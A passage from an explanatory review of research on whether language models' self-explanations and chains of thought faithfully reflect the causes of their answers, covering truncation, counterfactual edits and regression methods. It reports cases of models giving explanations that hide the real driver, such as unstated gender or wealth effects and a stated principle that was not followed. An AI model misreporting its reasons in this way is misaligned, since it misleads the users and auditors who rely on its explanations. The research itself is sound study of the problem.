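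Poché and colleagues' results don't show that the same bypass occurred in Mayne and colleagues' study. Their predictors were fairly small and didn't use reasoning. They also saw explanations of earlier examples and then predicted decisions about different texts, whereas Mayne and colleagues gave predictors an explanation of a nearly identical case. Poché and colleagues say their findings don't establish that explanations go unused. Explanations helped most on difficult emotion categories, such as anger and annoyance, which suggests that predictors rely on them more when they can't easily solve the task themselves.

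### People and models as observers

Results from model predictors may not apply to people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both kinds of predictor on yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them.

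Human accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, for an NSG of only about 5%. Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for people as well as models, but the human results don't support this, because accuracy didn't improve on one of the seven types of follow-up question and fell slightly on another. The main text includes no significance test for the overall increase.

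The volunteers' confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of this rise may have come from considering the questions a second time, but their comments show that explanations could also mislead them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

Language models seemed to benefit much more. When they judged explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, the stronger of two judges gained about 15 points on average and the weaker about 31. But the judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer. On one type of question, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from attempting more questions after reading an explanation, rather than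 from making better predictions.

On the questions that people also answered, the model judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, so the scores don't measure how much the same explanations would help a person. Hong and Roth explained much older models and used different questions, so the small human gain doesn't show that people would benefit as little from newer models' explanations.

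## Replacing or omitting reasoning that comes before an answer

Reasoning that a model writes before answering can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. If a hiring model compares two candidates' experience and then picks the first candidate, the comparison may have influenced the choice. An experimenter can test this by cutting, altering or replacing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

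If replacing or omitting the reasoning changes the answer, then the answer depended on that text, but the text may not give the full reason. For example, a model might write a one-sided comparison in favour of a candidate because she is listed first, then choose her based on that comparison. Replacing the comparison would change the answer, even though the text never mentions the order of the candidates.

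### Four ways to alter the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered chains of thought in four ways. They tested a now-outdated model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In the *truncation* test, researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. If the model gives the same answer with none of the reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably made no difference. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions.

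In the *mistake* test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include an error, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population had at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. The correct 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%, so the model evidently based its choice on the altered text and not just on prior knowledge.

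The other two tests check whether reasoning improves accuracy through something other than its stated content. In the *paraphrase* test, a model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model continued it. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests the original wording didn't contain hidden information that the model needed. In the *filler* test, the researchers replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy was no better than when the model answered immediately, so the extra text alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning.

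*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. This tests whether the model needed the text, whereas Lanham and colleagues' filler test measured whether meaningless text could work as well.

Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of each chain of thought because the last sentences almost always state the answer. Replacing a complete chain brings back label leakage, since the model can copy the stated answer and ignore the argument. An experimenter can avoid this by removing the stated answer before the swap or by replacing only the steps that lead up to it.

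### When the answer stays the same

A model may keep its answer because it corrected the error in its reasoning, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that it ignored the reasoning. If an experimenter changes "ten years' experience" to "two years" in a hiring model's reasoning, the CV still lists ten, and a model that checks its reasoning against the CV will keep its answer. Lanham and colleagues let the model write the rest of the reasoning after the mistake, so it had a chance to correct it. Some of the supposed mistakes may also have been harmless, since the researchers estimated only that at least 80% were plausible errors.

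The reasoning may also be redundant. A model might give two good arguments for the first candidate, either of which would be enough, so deleting one would not change its choice. Or it might reach the answer from the question alone and then write out the considerations it used. On the easiest science questions, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 96% with or without reasoning, so the reasoning could have changed few of its answers. It could still have accurately described how the model reached them.

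A comparison of model sizes fits this explanation. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models often reason less faithfully. It seems safer to say that larger models depend less on the written reasoning, because the researchers had no independent knowledge of either model's internal process. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and they also acknowledge that reasoning written after a conclusion is settled can still be faithful.

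To find out which explanation is right, an experimenter can read what the model writes after an inserted mistake, since the model may openly correct the mistake. To account for redundancy, the experimenter can remove the arguments together as well as separately, or choose questions that the model can't answer without working through them.

### Rewarding only the answer

Many current models learn to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer regardless of the steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether this training makes answers depend more on the reasoning. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small older model, on each of 40 tasks, mostly puzzles, algorithms and mathematics.

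They turned truncation into a score called *Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR):

CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

Here p_k is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after only the first k tokens of its reasoning, and p_T is the probability after all of it. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. If a hiring model has a 95% chance of choosing the first candidate before it starts reasoning, and that probability never changes, its CIR is 0.

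After training, CIR had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it was below 0.1. A score just under 0.1 is possible even when the reasoning affected the answer. If the probability of a model's final answer stayed at 50% for the first half of its reasoning and then jumped to 95%, CIR would be only about 0.1, using base-2 logarithms. But Yu and colleagues preferred tasks with more than two possible answers, where the probability can start much lower. A jump from 5% to 95% at the same point would give a CIR of about 0.36.

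A second experiment gives better evidence that some of the reasoning was dispensable. The researchers trained the model again on the same tasks but made it answer directly. A separate score measured whether another model could recover the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, direct answering did better by about 5 percentage points on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned did better by 18 points.

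Some of the dispensable reasoning had almost no content. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number puzzle, the model's entire reasoning became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text in its instructions.

On the hardest problems in a standard mathematics set, by contrast, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Yu and colleagues suggest that learning to solve these problems requires better intermediate reasoning. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses such a task, in which a model must follow links from a starting point to the end of a chain and cannot produce the answer in a single step. So outcome-based training can make reasoning important to the answer, but it does little to encourage a model to use its written steps if the model can learn the answer without them.

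Yu and colleagues also found two remedies. On eight tasks with very low scores, they first trained the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, without the final answers. With 64 examples per task, CIR later reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without this training. The second remedy was to add CIR to the reward, which raised CIR without reducing accuracy. Raising CIR makes the answer depend more on the text, but a model could still leave a bias out of that text. A high CIR is also weaker evidence once CIR is part of the reward, because the model may have learned to delay committing to an answer.

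### Transplanting reasoning

A transplant replaces a model's reasoning with a coherent argument from elsewhere, instead of damaging the original. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses transplants to study reasoning that a hint may have influenced. The researchers gave a reasoning model exam questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions where the hint raised the chance of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

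They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first sentence of that chain, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 answers each time. If the hinted answer becomes more likely as more sentences are included, the reasoning is influencing the model even without the professor's hint. This means reasoning can cause an answer even when it hides what led to that reasoning.

The transplant alone doesn't show that the hint produced the argument, because any argument for B would make B more likely. It would help to add a same-answer swap, where the experimenter transplants reasoning that reached B without a hint and checks whether the hinted reasoning affects the model's answer differently.

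*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) sets out a protocol with more controls, for diffusion language models, which fill in blanks across a text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. This lets the experimenter replace the reasoning while the decision is still blank. The model keeps its own evidence, which is either correct or corrupted, and receives one of five replacements:

- reasoning from a run with the same kind of evidence
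- reasoning from a run with the opposite kind
- reasoning from a run with no evidence
- the opposite reasoning with its tokens in random order
- blanks

The first replacement tests whether inserting new reasoning disrupts the model even when that reasoning fits the evidence. The scrambled version contains the same tokens as the opposite reasoning, shuffled among the same positions. If only the intact version changes the decision, the words alone can't explain the change. The full design has 4,500 runs across three models.

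Researchers can also give one model's chain of thought to a different model. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) examines when this helps the second model produce an answer, and warns against treating success as evidence that the chain is a faithful explanation. A clear solution to an algebra problem will help any competent reader, including one that would have solved it differently. The paper also notes that several models given the same reasoning may agree on a wrong answer.

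### Training on reasoning for the wrong problem

All these tests use models that have already learned what to do with reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) instead swapped the reasoning in the training data. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the correct path. For some models, they shuffled the traces between mazes, so that every maze had the correct path but a trace from an unrelated maze.

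Models trained on shuffled traces solved 83.3% of new mazes of the same type, though none of the traces they wrote was valid for the maze they were solving. Models trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and models trained only on paths solved 10.0%. The shuffled traces gave a much larger advantage in some tests on other kinds of maze.

The result shows that a trace can improve accuracy without describing how to solve the problem. So if a model does better when it writes out its reasoning, that is not evidence that the reasoning means what it appears to mean.

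A model trained only on mismatched traces is likely to learn to ignore their content, whereas one trained on matching traces may learn to use it. The result therefore doesn't show that models trained on correct traces ignore them. Valmeekam and colleagues found some indirect support for this distinction when they shuffled only part of the data. Accuracy fell with a few mismatched traces but recovered as the proportion of mismatched traces approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. An experimenter would have to swap the trace just before a normally trained model answers to find out whether the model depends on it.

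It is also unclear why the irrelevant traces helped. Models trained only on paths had no intermediate text, so they could do less computation before answering and had much less text to learn from. Training with meaningless filler of the same length would separate some of these effects from whatever the search traces contributed.

The benefit doesn't seem to be general. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried the same swap on artificial school maths problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, which shares two authors with the maze experiment. The training problems required up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems 23.

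| Training data | New mazes of the same type | Maths, up to 15 operations | Maths, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.0% | 87.6% | 17.7% |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| Traces from other problems | 83.3% | 81.7% | 17.4% |

On the maths problems, mismatched traces were slightly worse than none. Models trained on them could still solve most short problems, but on the hardest ones they scored little above the roughly 15% that a model would get by always answering zero. Correct traces clearly helped there, so the maze result doesn't show that the content of reasoning never matters.

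Even training on correct traces didn't guarantee valid reasoning. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace, and about half of those traces looked valid until compared with the problem. Most of these used the wrong quantity in some step. The answer can still be correct if, for example, two quantities happen to have the same value.

An invalid trace can also be useful. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the tokens in the first 30% of each trace's sentences and trained another model on the resulting traces. The model never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 24.7% for the model trained without traces. The unscrambled sentences probably still helped. The researchers stress that checking whether a trace is a valid solution is different from checking whether it records the computation that produced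 the answer.

### Asking for a reason first

In the affordable-housing experiment in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, three models played residents and answered matched questionnaires in three formats: choice only, choice followed by a brief explanation, and explanation followed by choice. Each model received 90 sets of matched prompts with four main questions per set, which gave 360 comparisons per model between the explanation-first and choice-only formats.

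The choices differed in 20.6% to 35.3% of these comparisons, depending on the model. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each run was a separate random sample.

Asking for the explanation after the choice is a useful comparison, because an explanation can't cause a choice that comes before it. If choices changed as often in this format as when the explanation came first, we should suspect random variation or the request for an explanation, rather than the reasoning. Repeating the choice-only format would help separate these two causes.

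If asking a hiring model for a reason first changes its choice, a company that asks for reasons only during audits might be auditing different decisions from the ones the model makes in everyday use.

### When another model reads the reasoning

*Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (2026) points out that deployed systems already pass reasoning between models. One model may propose an answer and another may check it. Swapping the rationale between them measures how much the model reading it depends on it, but not whether the rationale depended on the process that produced the original answer.

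Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, ran such a test on 400 questions that require facts from several passages. A DeepSeek model proposed an answer and a rationale. The same model then acted as the checker. It gave a final answer and judged whether the evidence supported the proposed one. The evidence and proposed answer stayed the same, but the checker saw the original rationale, a harmless paraphrase, no rationale, a version with a key fact changed, or a version that pointed to a different answer.

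| Rationale given to the checker | Support judgment changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3–14% | 1–3% |
| Harmless paraphrase | 1–4% | 0–1% |
| Key fact changed | 34–55% | 2–15% |
| Points to a different answer | 35–51% | 9–30% |

The ranges cover three sets of questions, and each change is relative to the original rationale. The corrupted rationales changed support judgments much more than answers, partly because the checker had a proposed answer to copy. When the researchers removed the proposed answer on 100 of the questions, answers changed more often, but still much less often than support judgments.

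The checker may have been right to change its support judgments, since its instructions told it to consider whether the rationale was faithful to the evidence. On the same 100 questions, Zhang and Wu asked for separate judgments of the answer and the rationale. When a key fact in the rationale was changed, the checker still considered the answer supported in 90% of cases but accepted the rationale in only 12%. With instructions that didn't mention checking the rationale, corrupting it still changed between 10% and 22% of support judgments, so the instructions explain much of the effect, but not all.

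Zhang and Wu call the original rationales "faithful", but they explicitly treat them as messages, not as records of the first model's thinking. If that model had picked its answer by position and then written an accurate summary of the evidence, the checker would have responded the same way.

Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-ToM*, tested Jev, a model that selects from a fixed list of options, on questions about what people know, believe or feel. For each question, they attached two reasons to the answer options, one supporting the correct answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Each reason accompanied the answer it supported in the aligned condition, and the two reasons changed places in the swapped condition.

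| Reasons attached to the options | Accuracy on questions Jev had earlier answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| Neutral text | 96.8% |
| Aligned | 99.0% |
| Swapped | 25.3% |

Since neutral text had no such effect, the extra text alone can't explain the fall. Jev may have chosen the option with the better reason, even though that reason supported the other option. Jev was given these reasons, so its sensitivity to them doesn't show whether it could report its own.

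On questions that Jev had previously got wrong, aligned reasons raised accuracy from 10.0% to 71.0%. Repeating the correct answer's reason beside every option raised it almost as much, to 69.4%, so Jev could use the reason to find the answer without being told which option it belonged to.

The size of the benefit also depended on which questions the researchers chose. In a separate experiment, aligned reasons improved Jev's accuracy by 51.4 points on a set that contained many earlier errors, but by only 3.7 points on new material. When Chung and colleagues offered every combination of answer and reason on the new material, 13.8% of the outcomes changed, but accuracy fell by only 0.4 points overall because the reasons corrected nearly as many answers as they made wrong.

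## Changing the case and checking whether the choice follows the stated reason

A stated reason usually has implications for other cases. If an employer says he hired a man over a woman because the man had more experience, he should prefer the woman when she has more experience. An experimenter can therefore use an explanation to predict which changes to the case should alter the choice and which shouldn't, then make those changes and compare the new choices with the predictions.

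### A criterion that follows the candidate

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of how people justify biased choices. They covered hiring and college admissions, gender and racial bias, and bias both for and against people's own group. Participants inflated the relative value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. Norton and colleagues argue that this lets people judge by social category while appearing unbiased, even to themselves.

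Bias Interrupters' *identifying bias in hiring guide* (2022) describes a swap of candidates' qualifications. People tended to choose a man for his experience when he had more experience but less education than the women he was competing with. When he had more education but less experience, they still chose him, but for his education.

Each explanation is reasonable on its own and fits its choice. But if experience mattered more than education, a woman should have won the second comparison.

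The shift doesn't show that any particular person was biased. If different people judge the two versions, some in the first group may really value experience more than education, and some in the second may really value education more. A control group that doesn't know the candidates' genders would show how common each view is. The experimenter could then estimate how many choices gender changed, but couldn't identify the people who made them.

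*Constructed Criteria* suggests that the flexible criterion helps produce the choice as well as excuse it afterward. In three studies, participants assigned male and female applicants to gender-stereotypical jobs. They decided that the job required the credentials that the applicant of the desired gender happened to have, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

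Fixing the criteria in advance changed people's choices. If they had simply chosen by gender and made up a reason afterwards, they should have made the same choice with a worse excuse. The stated criterion may therefore have been part of how they chose, even though gender determined which criterion they adopted. They may also have just wanted to avoid visibly contradicting themselves.

### Inserting a word

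A language model can judge both versions of a case without remembering the first, so an experimenter can run this kind of test thousands of times. Atanasova and colleagues introduced an early automated version in 2023. As *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes it, the test inserts random adjectives in front of nouns. If an insertion changes the model's answer but the explanation of the new answer omits the inserted word, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful. An insertion that leaves the answer unchanged provides no evidence about faithfulness.

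*The Probabilities Also Matter* gives an example from Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model. The model was told that three people were riding a carriage pulled by four horses, and had to decide whether this implied, contradicted or left open the statement "The horses are scrawny". It answered that the text left this open. When the researchers changed "four horses" to "four joyous horses", it switched to contradiction and gave the explanation that the horses were joyous, so they weren't scrawny. The reasoning is bad, since a joyous horse can be scrawny, but the explanation passes the test because it mentions "joyous", the word that changed the answer.

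A model could get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole question as its explanation. The explanation would mention every word that changed the answer, but a reader couldn't tell which words those were.

Something like this happened when Llama 2 70B answered a set of commonsense questions and then explained its answers. Its explanations left out 24.1% of the inserted words that had changed its answer, compared with 29.3% on pairs of sentences like the one about the horses. By this measure the commonsense explanations were more faithful, but they tended to be long and to repeat the question, and they mentioned words with little effect almost as often as words with a large effect.

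*The Probabilities Also Matter* therefore proposed the *correlational counterfactual test* (CCT), which measures whether explanations mention words more often when the words have more effect:

CCT = correlation between mention and effect

Mention is 1 if the explanation includes the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. Effect is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the possible answers. In a two-way choice, moving an answer from 49% to 51% gives an effect of 0.02, and moving it from 1% to 49% gives 0.48. The original test would have counted only the first change, because only the first changes which answer is more likely.

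On the CCT, Llama 2 70B scored 0.41 for the sentence pairs and only 0.08 for the commonsense questions, which reverses the original ranking.

### A worked example of phi-CCT

The CCT requires the probability of each answer, which developers of proprietary models don't always reveal. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, replaced the size of the effect with a yes-or-no measure of whether the model's answer changed. They call the result *phi-CCT*, after the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

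Suppose an experimenter makes 1,000 insertions and counts the results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | a = 60 | b = 40 | 100 |
| Answer stayed the same | c = 90 | d = 810 | 900 |

The formula is:

phi-CCT = (ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The explanations mention 60 of the 100 words that changed the answer (60%) and 90 of the 900 that didn't (10%). The phi coefficient between being mentioned and changing the answer is therefore (60 × 810 − 40 × 90) ÷ √(100 × 900 × 150 × 850), or about 0.42.

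A wordier model might mention 95% of the words that mattered and 95% of those that didn't. It would score 95% instead of 60% on the original test, but its phi-CCT would be zero because its mentions would be unrelated to whether a word mattered.

The score also depends on how often insertions change the answer. If half of the 1,000 insertions had changed it and the model had mentioned the inserted words at the same two rates, phi-CCT would have been about 0.52 instead of 0.42. Explanations that discriminate equally well can therefore score differently on different sets of questions, so it helps to report the two mention rates as well.

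Siegel and colleagues tested 31 pretrained models, which had only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version of each, which had also learned to follow requests. The models had between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. For each of three question sets, they tested 20,000 insertions from the 5% that another model judged most natural. Phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT across their settings, while the original test accounted for 6%.

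Larger models generally scored higher. Instruction-tuned models did better on the commonsense questions and worse on the sentence pairs. Siegel and colleagues attribute much of this difference to length, since longer explanations mention more words, both those that matter and those that don't. They found little evidence that instruction tuning made models better at distinguishing the two in their explanations.

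A rationalizer that uses only the case and the answer could also get a positive phi-CCT. Someone who saw only the sentence about joyous horses and the answer "contradiction" would probably point to "joyous", because nothing else in the sentence supports that answer. If the answer were still that the text left the matter open, they would have less reason to mention the word. To measure how much this contributes to the score, an experimenter could ask a different model to justify the same answers and compare the two scores.

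Siegel and colleagues also measured mentions crudely, by checking whether the explanation contained the inserted word or a form with the same stem. This check would miss synonyms, and it would count "joyous" as a mention even if the explanation used the word only to describe the scene and gave it no role in the decision.

### The nurse whose gender nobody mentioned

Explanations usually refer to concepts such as experience or age, not to single words, so Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed whole concepts in *Walk the Talk?*. In their first example, they asked GPT-3.5, now long outdated, to compare two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills.

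Over 100 trials, the model chose B 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. The model now chose A, the 54-year-old woman, 70% of the time.

Its explanations cited traits or skills in 85% of the original trials and 83% of the later ones, and age in 62% and 72%. They never cited gender. One explanation for favouring the original B was that nursing involves problem-solving. After the exchange, another was that A's age and experience might give her an advantage, although A was the same age in the version where she was a man.

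Averaged over the two versions, B won 52% of the time and the woman won 72%. So the differences in age, traits, skills and order had almost no net effect, although some of them could have mattered and cancelled out. The explanations may have been right to cite these differences, but they omitted gender, which had the largest effect.

### Estimating the effect of a concept

Matton and colleagues turned this comparison into a general method. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and write versions of the question that each changed or removed one concept. They then sampled 50 responses to each version from the model they were testing.

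A concept's *causal effect* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer probabilities for the original question and for the edited one, averaged over the possible edits. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In the nurse example, gender would have an effect of about 0.42, using natural logarithms.

A concept's *explanation-implied effect* is how often the explanations say it influenced the answer. For gender in the nurse example, this is zero. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two quantities across all its concepts. It is high if the model often cites the concepts that affect its answers and rarely cites the others.

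Fifty responses give a noisy estimate, and a question may contain only three or four concepts, so Matton and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the questions at once. They assumed that concepts of the same kind, such as those related to social identity, have effects of similar size, though not necessarily in the same direction. This makes the estimates more stable, but it can understate a concept's effect in a question where that effect is unusually large.

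They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions that tempt models to rely on stereotypes. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements while the rich man checked the oven, and the models had to say which man was generally incompetent. The models almost always answered that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models explained that the actions were ambiguous.

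When the researchers removed the men's incomes, both GPT models frequently chose the man who had asked for help. His action was as ambiguous as before, so ambiguity can't have been the whole reason for declining to choose. GPT-4o's explanations always cited the men's actions, which had an estimated effect of 0.03, and never cited their wealth, which had an estimated effect of 0.64.

Matton and colleagues think that safety training taught the models to avoid judgments when a question mentions social identity. This seems plausible, but the experiment tested the effect of mentioning income, not where that effect came from.

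The overall faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The 90% intervals were very wide, at 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o, so the ranking deserves little weight. A model can also score well despite serious omissions, as GPT-3.5 scored highest but its explanations hid a social bias most often.

On 30 medical questions, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.50. One question concerned a young woman with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never cited it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

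If two concepts were each enough for the choice, changing either one alone would have little effect, so a true explanation could look false. The same problem arises with redundant arguments in a chain of thought. Mayne and colleagues make the related objection that changing one feature at a time doesn't test whether an explanation captures how several features work together, so they allowed their own pairs of cases to differ in two features.

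### A principle that didn't hold

An explanation that states a principle makes a stronger claim than one that lists relevant features, because a principle implies what the model should do in other cases. One of Mayne and colleagues' pairs tested such a principle. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, and its explanation was that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures.

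In the second case, the men and women had changed places. The numbers were still equal, so the principle implied that the car should again stay on course. GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which killed the four men. All five models that read its explanation had predicted that it would stay on course. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation for the same dilemma and also failed to follow it.

Both of GPT-5.2's choices spared the women, so a preference for sparing women would explain them better than the stated principle. But each model answered each case only once, and the researchers picked this pair from thousands as an illustration. Repeated runs could rule out chance, and swapping other features, such as age, would show whether the model follows the principle when gender isn't involved.

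Mayne and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations mainly reflected models' trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task, rather than hidden prejudice. They checked which changed features made it more likely that all the predictors would be wrong after reading an explanation. When models predicted people's incomes, a change in education raised this risk by about 40% and a change in occupation by about 25%, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference.

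### Inferring the reason from many choices

An experimenter can also infer which factors influence a model's choices by analyzing hundreds of choices instead of editing one case, and then compare those factors with the model's stated reasons. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option scored low, medium or high on four attributes, which for the drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four. The model had to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice.

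The researchers used 400 problems to estimate how much weight a model gave each attribute, then tested the estimates on 100 new problems. They showed every problem with the options in both positions and the attributes in two orders. The estimates came from a logistic regression:

log-odds of choosing A = constant + sum of (weight × A's advantage) over the attributes

A's advantage on an attribute is the number of levels by which it beats B, from −2 to 2. Multiplying it by the weight gives that attribute's contribution to the choice.

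Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.5, safety 1.0 and durability 0.6. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on safety and two levels worse on durability, and the drugs are equal on adherence. The contributions are 1.5, 2.0 and −1.2. With a constant of zero, they add up to 2.3, which means a 91% chance of choosing A. Safety contributes most to the choice of A, even though the model generally gives more weight to efficacy. An explanation based mainly on efficacy would therefore match the model's general priorities but misdescribe this choice.

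The regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices across four model families, each tested with and without extended reasoning. The most important attribute in the regression matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time.

The gap between these figures overstates how often the models were wrong about their reasons. The regression's attribute is the one that best supports the option it predicts, and it predicted the wrong option about a fifth of the time. In those cases, a model that named an attribute favouring its real choice couldn't match the regression's. If all the matches came from correct predictions, the match rate among those predictions was about 76%.

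Some of the remaining disagreements were close calls. Freedman and Toni ran another analysis using the option the model actually chose. The model and the regression disagreed 42.0% of the time when the two leading attributes contributed almost equally, and 11.0% of the time when one attribute was clearly ahead.

The regression only reconstructs which attribute drove a choice, so when the model names a different one, the model might be right. Freedman and Toni checked this by editing 314 problems where the regression and the model disagreed. Removing the attribute the regression identified changed the choice in 59.2% of them, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model named. Setting the attribute to medium for both options instead gave 59.6% and 30.6%. The regression was therefore usually the better guide in these cases, though the named attribute often mattered too.

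When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of the border on its label, models named that attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

In another condition, the researchers started a new conversation and asked the same model to score how decisive each attribute was, without asking it to choose. The highest-scoring attribute matched the regression 61.3% of the time, about as often as the attribute that models named along with a choice. Making the choice therefore seems to have given a model no special insight into the reason for it. Much like Nisbett and Wilson's observers, the model did about as well by judging which attribute ought to matter. However, it was still the same model, so it could draw on the same priorities when scoring as when choosing.

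### Searching for the change that matters

The researchers in most of these experiments decided in advance which features to change. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a system called CHIVE to search for these features automatically. It collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations, and has another model flag unexpected behaviour. An investigating model then guesses the cause, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.

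In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). Despite these names, the function adds the second number to a random whole number smaller than the first, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in one of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" caused the error again, and "multiplier" and "offset" prevented it.

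Someone testing for known biases probably wouldn't think of this cause. In another case, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" led a model to turn a light comedy into a story of psychological decline, but "I love being accepted" did not.

CHIVE's explanations come from the investigating model, not from the model under investigation. Karvonen and colleagues think many of them are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they base their tests only on the measured effects of the edits. They count a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. The false claims tend to sound plausible because they were also guesses that the investigating model chose to test.

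An experimenter could test Gemma's explanations against these results by asking why it gave the wrong range and checking whether its answer implies that new names would help. Karvonen and colleagues did something similar after training models on CHIVE's explanations, measuring whether the models' new explanations helped other models predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident claims about specific edits that often didn't have the stated effect.

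The researchers got better results when they trained models simply to answer whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved even on kinds of prompts not included in the training, such as ones with a planted hint. But the improvement doesn't seem to have come from self-knowledge. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's training data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage for models' own explanations, but most of the models they tested were much larger.

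### When an edit changes more than one thing

The main objection to all these tests is that changing a feature of a text also changes its wording, and models can be sensitive to small wording changes that have nothing to do with meaning. For example, replacing "he" with "she" changes a patient's gender, but the model may be responding to the different word rather than to the gender.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when the patient's gender was changed, and 14.1% when one sentence was paraphrased and the gender was left alone. The difference is about seven questions and isn't statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

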